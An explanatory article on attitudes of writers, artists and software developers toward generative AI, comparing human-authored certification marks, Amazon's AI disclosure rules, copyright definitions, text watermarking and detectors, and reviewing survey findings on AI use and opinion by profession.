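# Writers, artists and developers on generative AI, and the labelling of human and machine-written text

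## Background: machine-written text and the kinds of label

Generative AI is software, trained on large collections of existing work, that produces text, images, sound or code in response to instructions. It reached a wide public in 2022, first through image generators and then, at the end of November, through ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. Writers, artists and software developers soon found that it could produce passable versions of the work they sell. Many writers and artists oppose it, while most developers now use it and view it favourably. People in both groups also argue over whether text should be labelled as written by a person or a machine.

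Much of the argument about labelling depends on the terms "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". Text is AI-generated if a model produced the wording, even if a person edited it afterwards. It is AI-assisted if a person worded it but used a model for other work, such as research, outlining or correction. Institutions disagree about which uses of a model count as assistance.

### How a language model writes

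A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. It works one token at a time, and a token can be a character, a word or part of a phrase. Google DeepMind's *SynthID* gives the example of a sentence that begins "My favorite tropical fruits are". The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including mango, lychee, papaya and durian. The program then draws one at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes each token x_t as a sample from p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the distribution given all the preceding text. The process repeats until the model produces an end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

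A language model outputs a string of ordinary characters. If a novelist and a model write the same sentence, the two versions are identical letter for letter, and neither contains a record of its origin. Because the model's output depends on a random draw, the same request can also produce a different text each time, so there is no master copy to compare with a suspect passage. An AI company could in principle store everything its model wrote and search for matches, but Dathathri and colleagues point out that this takes scale and coordination and means keeping every user's exchanges. They also describe machine text as often indistinguishable from human writing. A reader who wants to know where a text came from therefore needs further information, which a label is meant to provide.

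### Four kinds of label

People use the word "label" for four things, which differ in who makes the claim and in what backs it.

| Kind of label | Who makes the claim | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure: a statement that the maker of a work used AI | The author or publisher | Their word |
| Human-made mark: a logo or certificate stating that a person, not a model, wrote the work | The author, or a certifying company | A signed declaration, and in some schemes a review of drafts |
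| Machine-readable mark: a signal in a file or in the text itself that software can read | The company whose model produced the text | A secret key, or data attached to the file |
| Detector's verdict: an estimate, from the wording alone, of whether a model wrote the text | Whoever runs the software | Statistical resemblance to machine writing |

Suppose a novelist plans a thriller, writes half the chapters, has a chatbot draft the other half, and then heavily rewrites those drafts. The novelist publishes the book through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service.

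Under Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, the novelist must disclose the use of AI despite the rewriting, because Amazon counts text that an AI tool created as AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If the novelist had written every chapter and used the chatbot only to brainstorm or catch errors, the book would be AI-assisted and would not need disclosure. The novelist must tell Amazon, but the guidelines don't require anyone to tell the buyer. Amazon uses software and human reviewers to enforce its guidelines and can remove a book, but at first it has only the novelist's word. Conventional publishers rely on writers' honesty in much the same way. According to McGrath (2026), in *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated*, Coach House Books in Toronto asks its writers to be upfront about AI-generated material, and its editorial director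 considers detection tools unreliable.

A human-made mark indicates that a person wrote the text. The Authors Guild, the largest professional organisation of American writers, reserves its "Human Authored" logo for books written by people, allowing for the trivial amount of text that a grammar checker contributes. An author submits the book's details, signs a licence agreement and receives a numbered mark, and the public can look the title up in a database. Authors who are not members pay $10 a title and pass an identity check by an outside firm, according to the Guild's announcement opening the scheme to them. The identity check does not establish how the book was written.

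This is self-certification, in which the author vouches for the work and nobody routinely checks. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* likewise depends on a legal declaration by the author. John Degen, who heads the union, wrote in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), published in the newsletter The Book (and Bird) Room, that such a declaration is a promise to the reader and has nothing to do with proof. Some private schemes ask for more. According to *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026), a report from Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社), the British start-up Books By People takes applications from publishers and uses analytical software and human reviewers to examine the author's declaration, the manuscript's revision history and other traces of the writing process. Marks also differ in what they certify. Authortegrity, a private certificate that Writer Beware's *Dear Author,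 Are You Human?* described before its launch, was to accept any book with at least half its content created by a person, a threshold the example novel might have narrowly met.

The AI company adds machine-readable marks, so a novelist who uses a chatbot doesn't have to do anything. One form is provenance data, a record of origin attached to a file, which is not carried over when somebody copies the words into a manuscript. The other is a watermark in the words themselves. Google's Gemini, for example, uses a watermark called SynthID-Text, which influences the choice among equally likely words so that the pattern of choices "acts as a key", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

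Dathathri and colleagues, who built the watermark, changed only the random draw that picks each token. Before each draw, the program combines the last four tokens with a secret key to make a seed, then uses the seed to assign every candidate token a 0 or a 1 for each round of a small tournament. For a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates from the model's usual probabilities and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher number in each pair advances, with ties broken at random, and the winner of the last round enters the text. Averaged over all seeds, each token comes up exactly as often as it would without the watermark, so a reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers for every token in a passage and take their mean, which should be near one half for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text.

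How much higher the score is depends on how free the choice was. In a single round with two candidates, at least one has a 1 with probability 3/4 if they are different words, but only 1/2 if the program drew the same word twice. The expected score is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 × P(the two draws differ). With four equally likely fruits, the draws differ three times in four, and the score is about 0.69. Where only one continuation is plausible, the score stays at 0.5 and there is no watermark to detect. Longer text is easier to detect because each token adds a little evidence. Google DeepMind puts the minimum at about three sentences.

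In the novel, the chatbot's chapters start with a strong signal, and the novelist's rewriting gradually removes it. The seed for each token depends on the four tokens before it, so replacing one token changes the score at that position and at the next four. The chapters the novelist wrote unaided carry no signal, and neither would chapters from a chatbot whose maker adds no watermark.

Anyone with a copy of the book, such as a reviewer or a prize judge, can run it through an AI-text detector without a key or permission. Detectors either measure statistical features of a text or use a model trained on examples of human and machine writing. Both methods rely on differences between human and machine writing, and Dathathri and colleagues warn that these may shrink as language models improve. They also say that detectors perform inconsistently, do poorly on kinds of text unlike their training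 examples, and may raise more false alarms for groups such as non-native speakers. A detector could flag a chapter the novelist wrote and pass one the chatbot wrote. The Book (and Bird) Room complains of a "gotcha" trend in which people feed other writers' work into detectors and denounce the author if the result suggests any use of AI.

And if the novel carries no label at all? Then the reader has learned nothing. Its author may have written every word and never applied for a mark, or may have told Amazon about the chatbot and nobody else. Suspicion can still do damage. Hachette dropped the horror novel *Shy Girl* from future publication over concerns that its author, Mia Ballard, had used AI, and Ballard denies having done so, as Waring (2026) recounts in *Should we label books as written by humans?*

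### From the first protests to the national marks

Protests and bans came first. Marks that a reader could see on a book took about two more years.

- December 2022: Artists uploaded an image rejecting AI pictures thousands of times to ArtStation, a portfolio site for professionals, after such pictures appeared on its homepage, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) and Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*.
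- December 2022: Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT because too few of them were correct, as ITPro reported in *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*.
- 20 February 2023: The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories alongside 700 legitimate ones, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).
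- May to September 2023: Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike, with generative AI among their main concerns, as the law firm account in Fasken's *The WGA Strike* (2023) relates.
- September 2023: Amazon began to require AI disclosure from authors who publish through KDP, as Cader (2023) noted in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*.
- October 2024: Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text and released it as open-source software, Axios reported.
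- January 2025: The Authors Guild opened its Human Authored mark to members, the first such scheme from a national writers' organisation.
- March 2026: The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, launched its own Human Authored scheme at the London Book Fair, as Dillon (2026) records in *Human Authored*.
- 2 August 2026: A European Union duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output took effect, with a delay until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the law firm summary in Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act*.
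- October 2026: Books By People announced that Britain's Intellectual Property Office had registered its certification mark, 中央社 reported.
- Late November 2026: The Writers' Union of Canada opened a Human Authored scheme to its members, and close to a hundred authors had registered by the next morning, according to The Book (and Bird) Room.

### Attitude, use and public position

The novelist in the example might loathe generative AI, use it anyway to meet a deadline, and sign a petition for compulsory labels in the same week without being inconsistent, because attitude, use and public position are different things. An attitude is a judgement about a tool or its effect on a profession. Use is what somebody does with the tool at work, and employers and competitors shape it as much as opinion does. A public position is what a person or an organisation declares or demands in front of others,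 including colleagues and customers.

The Human Authored schemes assume that the three can occur separately. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, said at the launch that the mark "isn't about rejecting technology". A writer who does research with a chatbot every day can still use the mark. Waring, writing in a British student newspaper, concludes that most authors, including those who use AI themselves, want the text of books to remain human-written.

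A developer may like AI tools and work with them all day, yet not be allowed to paste their output into an answer on Stack Overflow. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the ban began as a temporary measure, was still in place in July 2026 and covered even the use of AI to reword an answer. The site's moderators adopted it to protect the quality of answers, so it is poor evidence of whether programmers like the tools.

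The same caution applies to writers. At a conference for around 200 writers and publishing professionals in Birmingham in June 2026, an audience member asked a panel whether any of them would use AI in their work. Dillon, reporting for the Society of Authors, describes the answer as a collective and resounding no. The panellists may well have described their habits accurately, but they were speaking in public, at an event where the Society's staff were handing out Human Authored badges, and they might have answered an anonymous questionnaire differently.

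Registrations are also hard to interpret. By September 2026, more than 1,400 authors had registered over 2,000 books with the British scheme, declaring that no model wrote them. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* explains that the scheme permits the use of AI for research and brainstorming, so some of these authors may still use it. The count also excludes many British writers who have never used a chatbot, because the scheme admits only members of the Society and books published since 2020.

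## Where human-written text ends and machine-written text begins

The British scheme can allow research and brainstorming with a chatbot because its declaration is about the wording of the book. The American and Canadian schemes, Amazon's rules and American copyright law also focus mainly on wording, but they differ over how much of the wording a model may write or alter. The Authors Guild has changed its position on outlines.

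### The definitions in use

The Authors Guild tolerates only a "de minimis" amount of machine text, a legal term for a quantity too small to matter. When it launched its mark, research and brainstorming with a model did not disqualify a book, according to its *AG Launches Human Authored Certification to Preserve Authenticity in Literature*. By early 2026 the terms also allowed outlining. After authors objected, the Guild removed the words "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the definition, conceding in *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* that a detailed outline from a model can replace human creativity and shape the whole manuscript.

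The text must now be "fully authored by one or more human beings and not generated by GAI", the Guild's abbreviation for generative AI. A model may generate or modify a trivial amount of the text, for instance when it checks grammar or compiles an index.

The definition still concerns only the text, and deleting a permission from it did not add a prohibition. The Guild put its restriction on outlines in the accompanying guidance. An earlier version of the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* let authors outline with a model if the work was preparatory and no generated text reached the book. The current version allows this "only at a very high level". Using a model to develop characters and plot now falls outside the "spirit" of the mark, even if the author writes every word. It is unclear whether doing so would break the licence agreement or only go against the Guild's guidance.

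The Guild has tightened its rule on editing too. Its earlier test was whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim to be a co-author. That allowed a lot of editing by machine, since human editors often rewrite sentences without being able to claim co-authorship. Now a tool may correct errors and suggest changes to individual words, but a book in which a model has rewritten full sentences is ineligible for certification. Titles, tables of contents and indexes are exempt. Cover art is not part of the certified text, but authors may not put the mark on a cover that a model made.

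In Britain, the Society of Authors groups research and brainstorming with spelling and grammar checks as "assistive purposes", according to Wiggin.

The Writers' Union of Canada has a longer definition, under which the text must be the author's "own intellectual creation", result from their "skill, labour, and judgment", and not come from a model "by the use of AI prompts". Acceptable uses of AI include research, brainstorming, outlining and "any other use that does not generate text". Read literally, the last phrase would exclude outlining with a chatbot, because an outline is text. The union presumably means text that ends up in the book, so it has kept the permission that its American partner withdrew. It also tells the public that the mark means the author wrote the book "without the use of generative artificial intelligence". This is a broader claim than the one its members sign, which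 lets them use AI for tasks such as research.

Amazon KDP classifies text by who first created it, so an author must disclose a model's draft even after heavily rewriting it. Text that the author created counts as AI-assisted rather than AI-generated, even if the author then used a tool to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it. Amazon still uses the definition of AI-generated content that Cader quoted in September 2023, and that definition sets no minimum amount.

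American copyright law, by contrast, divides a book into parts. The US Copyright Office treats machine-generated passages as "unclaimable material" in *Registration of Works with AI Transcript*, the record of a public briefing. An author can register a book that contains such passages but cannot claim the passages themselves. The publishing commentator Jane Friedman notes in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* that authors do not lose their copyright just because they had help from AI, although some agents and publishers tell them they do.

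The US Copyright Office set out its test most fully in a January 2025 report on copyrightability. Copyright covers what a human author expresses, so a writer who consults a model's outline without copying it into the work loses no protection. Someone who only types prompts is not the author of the output, because prompts alone do not give enough control over how a current model expresses the idea. People who work with generated text can still claim any of their own writing that remains perceptible in the output, their creative changes to the output, and their creative selection or arrangement of the passages. The Office judges case by case whether these contributions are enough.

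Two months later a federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the judges did not need to decide how much human work is enough.

### Eight cases

In the table, "qualifies" means the author could use the human-made mark. "Probably" means the institution has no specific rule, so the answer is an inference from its general definition. Amazon requires disclosure only for the cases listed as AI-generated.

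| Case | Authors Guild | Society of Authors | Writers' Union of Canada | Amazon KDP | US copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author runs a spell-check | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies | AI-assisted | Covers the whole text |
| A model translates the author's own text | Original qualifies; translation does not | Translation probably does not qualify | Original qualifies; translation does not | AI-generated | Covers the original; probably not the model's wording |
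| A model outlines, the author writes | Unclear unless the outline is "very high level" | Probably qualifies | Qualifies | AI-assisted | Covers the author's text |
| The author heavily rewrites a model's draft | Does not qualify if more than a trifle of the draft survives | Probably does not qualify | Probably does not qualify | AI-generated | Covers the author's creative changes, not what survives of the draft |
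| A model polishes the author's draft | Qualifies only if the changes are trivial | Unclear beyond spelling and grammar | Unclear beyond spelling and grammar | AI-assisted | Covers the author's expression, not the model's additions |
| A novel contains a few generated sentences | Unclear: "trifling" has no number | Probably does not qualify | Probably does not qualify | AI-generated | Covers everything except those sentences |
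| A model cleans up the author's dictation | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably AI-assisted | Covers the author's expression |
| A human ghostwriter writes the book | Text qualifies; unclear who signs | Unclear | Named author cannot sign | No AI to disclose | Covers the text |

Only spell-checking is classified the same way everywhere. The sharpest conflict is between rewriting and polishing. Suppose one writer drafts a chapter and has a chatbot polish it, and the chatbot replaces 70% of the words. Another writer asks the chatbot for a draft and replaces 70% of the words by hand. Amazon's definition makes the first chapter AI-assisted, because the author created it and the tool improved it, even though 70% of the wording is the machine's. The second writer must disclose a chapter with only 30% machine wording. Amazon might object that replacing most of a chapter goes beyond improving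 it, but its definition sets no limit. The Guild would reject both chapters.

Another gap is that the Guild has not explained whether an author may deliberately generate a sentence and keep it. Ten sentences of fifteen words each make up one six-hundredth of a 90,000-word novel, which most people would call trifling. However, the Guild's examples of permitted text come from grammar checkers and indexing, and it does not allow a model even to rewrite full sentences. If the exception does cover a few generated sentences, the same novel could carry a Human Authored mark and also require an AI disclosure to Amazon. A model-made index leads to the same result more directly, because the Guild permits it by name and Amazon's definition of generated text has no exception for indexes.

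Translation is easier for the writers' organisations because a translation has its own copyright. The Guild certifies it separately and wants the mark to make clear which text it covers. Translators who belong to the Writers' Union of Canada can register translations they wrote themselves, according to the union's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A German novelist who runs a finished book through a model therefore has a human-written original and a machine-written English edition. This is consistent, but it doesn't help English readers distinguish that edition from a novel that a model invented, and Amazon puts both in the same category.

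None of the publishing definitions mentions dictation, which matters to writers who cannot type comfortably. If an author says "she opens the door, no, the gate" and the software writes "She opens the gate", the change is close to correcting an error. If the author rambles for twenty minutes and the model returns three tidy pages, most of the wording comes from the model. Many sessions will fall between the two.

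A ghostwritten book produced without a model meets the Guild's definition of "human-written". But the Guild also checks identities to make sure that the people who certify a book are its authors, and it requires every co-author to sign. Its guidance does not cover a celebrity whose ghostwriter stays anonymous. The Canadian mark excludes some entirely human-written books, because the person signing must have created the text "as sole author". The celebrity could not honestly sign, and two people who openly wrote a book together cannot register it either.

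Even a clear rule is hard to apply if the author doesn't know how the text was written. One reader who commented on Friedman's article imagined a manuscript that had taken years. The author might not know whether the first developmental editor had used AI, or might have deleted the conversation that would show whether a chatbot rewrote a paragraph in the third draft. Another commenter wondered about a sentence that blended a program's suggestion with the original. The Canadian union declines to advise on individual books and leaves the judgement to the author, who also makes a legal declaration.

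### Words, ideas and responsibility

Much of this disagreement comes from mixing up who chose the words, who had the ideas, and who takes responsibility for the result. In ordinary authorship, one person usually fills all three roles, but using a model makes it easy to separate them.

Researchers who build detectors have begun to separate a text's content from its expression. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) places texts on two axes, one for each, and distinguishes four types of AI participation. A novel that a person writes from a model's detailed outline has machine content and human expression, while a human draft that a model has heavily polished has human content and machine expression. Labelling both "partly AI" hides this difference, which most readers would probably want to know about.

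Copyright depends on who wrote the words, because it protects expression and not ideas. The British and Canadian marks also depend on who wrote the words. Canada's phrase about skill and judgment might suggest that the ideas must be the author's own too, but authors are allowed to outline with a model, which suggests otherwise. Amazon also looks at the words, but it asks whether a person or a model first wrote them, regardless of how many remain after editing.

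The Guild says that it mirrors the Copyright Office, and its formal definition is about text. But its members complained about AI-generated ideas, and its guidance now restricts those too. The Guild justifies this by saying that characters and plot become part of the text. Copyright law offers some support, since a sufficiently detailed plot or character can count as expression. But the argument has no clear limit, because a single plot twist from a chatbot also becomes part of the text, and a high-level outline may contain several.

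The composer and poet Lera Auerbach openly takes the stricter position. The mark in Auerbach's *Made by Humans* is for work that human beings "conceived, developed, and brought into being", and it excludes work in which generative systems originate or materially transform expressive content. An author could not use it if a model had supplied the plot or substantially rewritten the draft. This rule fits what many people mean by human creativity better than a rule about wording does. It is also harder to apply, because a writer can usually tell whether a paragraph came from a chatbot but may not remember where an idea came from.

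Responsibility differs from the other criteria because it can't separate human-written books from machine-written ones, since somebody is answerable for nearly every published book, including one written by a model. Under this criterion, an author is whoever reads the text, adopts it and answers for its faults, whatever produced the words. Publishing already relies on it heavily, as when an author warrants to a publisher that a book is original. Amazon requires authors to make sure that both AI-generated and AI-assisted material follows its content rules, according to *Amazon KDP AI content guidelines*, a copy of the text on the forum LessWrong. A label based on responsibility would identify who is answerable for errors, which matters for a medical handbook, but it wouldn't show how the book was written.

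A blog post on the University of Kent's *AI-generated content, trust and authorship* raises the corresponding doubt about whether watermarks reveal enough about the ideas and judgement behind a text. They can't, because a watermark is a pattern in the words. A scholar who dictates an original argument for a model to write up may produce a strongly watermarked article, while a student who paraphrases a chatbot's argument by hand may produce one with no watermark.

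### Two categories or many

Critics of two-way labels argue that most writing with AI is mixed and that a yes-or-no answer misdescribes it. AI Apps for Authors (2026), a website about AI tools for writers with an obvious interest in the matter, complains that the Guild's mark creates "two buckets". It says the scheme lumps a writer who asks ChatGPT for ten plot twists and turns the worst into something brilliant together with somebody who typed "write me a thriller" and published the result. But the rules the site itself described allowed brainstorming, so the first writer qualified for the mark. The example fits the Guild's current guidance better, because a plot twist is part of the plot.

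The objection is stronger for the rewritten and polished drafts. If the Guild refuses its mark to a writer who let a model smooth a third of the sentences, that writer's book goes unmarked, just like the machine-written thriller. *We need to be able to talk about AI use*, a LessWrong post, calls "Did a human write this?" a badly formed question. It treats authorship as a spectrum and proposes five levels.

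A defender of the two-way mark can reply that it states only that no model wrote the text, and was never meant to classify every book. That statement is either true or false of a polished draft, just as it is of a thriller. On this view, people shouldn't infer anything about a book from the absence of a mark. The defence is logically sound, but in practice it depends on whether shoppers make that inference. It also doesn't apply to Amazon's scheme, which tries to sort every use of AI into one of two categories.

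Several people have proposed finer scales. Plagiarism Today's *The Gradient of AI Usage* (2024) has ten steps. At the low end AI is a writing aid, around steps four and five it becomes a co-author, and from six to ten it is the primary author and the human only edits. The article predicts that people will grow more comfortable with the middle steps over time. VerifiedHuman, a voluntary certification platform founded in 2023, uses a five-level spectrum to define the point at which AI "crosses from tool to creator", so it still needs a dividing line.

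In *AI Influence Level (AIL)*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2023) puts grading into practice by giving separate grades to parts of one web page. The original essay is at level 0 because Miessler wrote it unaided. The header picture is at level 3, as are later sections that an AI assistant called Kai wrote under Miessler's direction. These grades are more informative than any single label, but the note explaining them is a dense paragraph about who chose the design, who wrote the definitions and who asked for better spacing. Few people would read a note like that on the back of a novel. Miessler also had to add a level to the scale, and the top two levels now carry the tags "Idea" and "Started by". The scale originally measured how much AI contributed, and it now also measures who had the idea.

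That is one reason to doubt that readers will make sense of fine grades. Another is that the same number means different things on different scales. Miessler's level 3 includes text that a model wrote to a person's instructions, while at step three on Plagiarism Today's gradient AI is still only a writing aid. A shopper who saw "AI: 3" on a cover would have to know which scale the publisher had used and remember what 3 meant on it.

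Grades also add to the disputes they are supposed to settle, because each extra level creates another boundary to argue about. A two-way label has one boundary, a five-level scale has four and a ten-step scale has nine. Authors who grade themselves have a reason to choose the more flattering side of each. A signed declaration is easier to enforce if it contains a single condition that the author either met or broke.

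Percentages have problems too, although they look more exact than levels. Verify My Writing, a commercial service that Friedman describes, uses the detector Pangram to score a manuscript from 0 to 100 and awards a seal at 95 or above. Because the score reflects both the likelihood and the amount of human writing, a reader cannot tell whether a 90 means that a tenth of the book looks machine-written or that all of it looks slightly suspect. The score also describes only the wording, so a book that follows a model's outline chapter by chapter could still score 100.

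Fine grades are hardest to justify in a logo on a cover, which a buyer looks at for a second or two. An editor, a prize jury or a university has more time and can ask what the author meant. A plain sentence such as "a model translated this book from German and the author revised the translation" may serve them better than a number, because they can understand it without learning a scale. Austrian publishers rejected a general AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires the parties to disclose the use of AI in their agreement, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software. A contract can include more detail than a sticker, but buyers in a bookshop see none of it unless the publisher prints it.

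## What surveys of writers, artists and developers show

Most software developers use generative AI at work and like it. Most visual artists who answer surveys neither use it nor like it, and writers are divided. This ranking is consistent across surveys, but the surveys don't reliably show how large the gaps are, because their questions differed and almost all their respondents were volunteers.

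### Software developers

Stack Overflow, which bans AI-written answers on its site, runs the largest of these surveys. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the 14,428 people who answered its question about attitudes to using AI tools at work, 62% were favourable, 21.5% unfavourable and 15% neutral. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) found 60% favourable and 20% unfavourable. The share who were "very favorable" rose from 23% to 32% between the two surveys, but a change in wording may have contributed. The milder option went from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which could have led people who simply like the tools to choose "very favorable". Favourable opinion remains below its 2024 level of 72%, reported in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025).

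The figures on trust look far more dramatic. Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output in 2026, "a huge increase" from 31% the year before. The two numbers come from different questions. In 2025 the site asked how much developers trusted the accuracy of the output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", and 33% trusted it while 46% distrusted it. In 2026 it offered statements about when people trust the output:

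- 48% trust it when they can easily verify it.
- 16% trust it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions.
- 16% trust it for low-risk tasks only.
- 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.
- 12% do not trust it for most work tasks.

The 87% is the sum of the first four. A developer who doubts the accuracy of AI code and therefore tests every line would probably have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026, without any change of mind. Trust may well have risen, since the tools improved a great deal over the year, but these questions can't show by how much. Stack Overflow also gives different figures for trust in 2025 on different pages (29%, 31% and 33%).

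Use is high in both years. In 2025, 79% of respondents used AI tools in their development process, 47% of them every day. In 2026 Stack Overflow instead asked which kinds of AI tools or agents people used in their "role at work", and it changed how it identified professional developers, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains. The site reports that 80% use AI for at least an hour a day, although that figure may cover only people who use it daily. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that developers mainly use AI to write code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%), and that only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

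Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) found less favourable opinions. It collected 5,463 responses between July and September and asked developers for their "overall opinion regarding AI". Its summary gives 49% positive and 42% negative, but the published counts give 50% and 39%. The broader question probably explains some of the difference from Stack Overflow's 62%, since a developer can value a coding assistant but dislike AI as a whole.

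### Game workers

Game studios employ programmers, artists and writers, so an industry survey can ask all three groups the same question. *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), from the organisers of the Game Developers Conference, surveyed more than 2,300 people, 54% of them in the United States, and asked what impact generative AI was having on the game industry. Just over half (52%) said it was negative, 7% positive and 30% mixed.

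| Occupation or level | Finding |
|---|---|
| Visual and technical artists | 64% say the impact is negative |
| Designers and writers (one category) | 63% say the impact is negative |
| Programmers | 59% say the impact is negative |
| Executives | 19% say the impact is positive |
| Upper management | 47% use generative AI at work |
| Studio directors | 36% use it |
| Staff below them | 29% use it |

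The negative share was 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. GDC warns that changes to the 2026 survey, including recruiting more marketers, executives and investors, make comparison with earlier years difficult. Business staff view AI more favourably than artists and programmers do, so recruiting more of them should have lowered the negative share. The rise is therefore probably real, though it may not be as steep as it looks. Outlook Respawn's *Survey Indicates Falling Generative AI Use Among Game Developers* (2026) reports on a separate survey by the Game Developer Collective and the research firm Omdia, in which 47% of developers expected generative AI to harm the quality of games and 11% expected it to help. Those figures had hardly changed, while use of generative AI fell from 36% to 29% in a year.

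GDC found that 36% of game workers use generative AI at work. Of those, 81% use it for research or brainstorming, 47% for help with code, 19% to make game assets and 5% to build features that players encounter. Some people probably hid their use. One game designer told GDC about keeping quiet "for fear of backlash", and a marketing manager who is "outspokenly against AI" admitted to trying out ideas on ChatGPT.

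### Writers

The most widely quoted British figures are nearly three years old. In January 2024 the Society of Authors invited its 12,500 members and other authors to answer a survey and received 787 responses, according to downthetubes' *A third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing work to AI* (2024). Translators were the most likely to use generative AI, at 37%, followed by non-fiction writers at 25%, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. Some 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to it. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 65% of fiction writers expected it to reduce their future income. The Society and four other creative bodies published a joint report, *Brave New World?*, in January 2026, but the percentages in Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative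 Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* match those of 2024, so they don't measure what has happened since.

Clementine Collett, a researcher at Cambridge, surveyed 258 published British novelists between February and May 2025. A third used AI in their writing process, mostly to look things up. Their views of AI depended on the use. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 97% were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels and 87% about it writing short sections, compared with 43% for editing and 30% for finding general facts. Of the novelists surveyed, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, often through the loss of side jobs such as copywriting, and 85% expected it to do so in future.

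*A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025), by the American ghostwriting agency Gotham Ghostwriters and the business author Josh Bernoff, is the broadest survey of writers. It covers 1,190 writing professionals, including marketers, journalists, ghostwriters and editors, and a separate group of 291 fiction authors. Among the professionals, 61% used AI at least sometimes and 26% used it daily. The share using it at least sometimes ranged from 84% of "thought leadership" writers, who write articles for executives and experts, to 44% of journalists and 33% of copy editors. Among fiction authors, 42% used AI at least sometimes and about half never used it.

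Only 7% of the writing professionals who use AI ever publish generated text without significant editing. But 63% of them, or about 38% of all the writing professionals in the survey, sometimes have a model generate text and then edit it. Amazon would count the edited text as AI-generated if it appeared in a book.

Writers who use AI view it much more favourably than those who don't. Gotham Ghostwriters classed 15% of the professionals as advanced users, meaning they use AI daily and for at least six kinds of task each week. Of these, 57% called AI a positive force for the writing profession, compared with 3% of non-users and 25% of the whole sample. Among fiction authors, 61% of users and 1% of non-users called it positive.

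Opinions on labels also vary with AI use. Among all the professionals, 82% said that AI-generated content should always carry a label, and 60% said the same of content generated "with the aid of AI". Support was 55% and 25% among advanced users, compared with 97% and 91% among non-users. The distinction between generation and assistance therefore matters most to the writers who use AI most, whose work would carry many more labels if AI-assisted content had to be labelled too.

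Of the 806 freelancers and small-agency workers, 40% said AI had reduced their income, 53% saw no change and 7% said AI had increased it. Respondents judged AI's effect themselves, so a copywriter who lost clients may have blamed AI for a cut in marketing budgets, or blamed budget cuts when the cause was AI. According to *AI and the Writing Profession*, Gotham Ghostwriters was still collecting answers for a second edition in late 2026 and plans to publish the results early next year.

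### Visual artists

Visual artists are the group most hostile to generative AI. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 illustrators, designers, animators and other professionals between October 2025 and January 2026. Most came through online communities and had to show a portfolio or other evidence that they worked as artists. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI (92% strongly), and 85% never used it in their work. Fifty-four percent said it had reduced their income, and 43% reported no effect.

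Few artists could avoid AI altogether. About 45% came across AI-generated images in their work every day, often because a client had sent one as a starting point. Roughly a third said their bosses or clients encouraged them to use AI, a third said they were discouraged from using it, and a third said neither. Encouragement tended to come from formal employers who expected savings, and discouragement from clients worried about copyright, quality and reputation. Other artists also put pressure on their peers not to use AI. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that "being caught with AI art is a death sentence" in any serious field. This pressure makes it hard to know how much of the 85% reflects preference and how much reflects fear of colleagues.

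In a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, 58% said they had lost work to generative AI, yet respondents' income rose by 10% over the year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Some photographers may have lost commissions but won others at higher fees. PetaPixel also reports a total loss of about $1.4 million and an average of $48,000 a person. These figures suggest that only about 29 people reported an amount, so the average is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

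Recent data specifically on illustrators is more limited. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) describes a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide that found declining income growth, but the decline alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

### Who answers

None of these surveys drew a random sample of a profession. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to take part. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Many developers now ask a chatbot simple questions instead of visiting the site, so the survey may miss some enthusiasts as well as some opponents. Fewer than half of respondents to the 2026 survey answered the question about attitudes.

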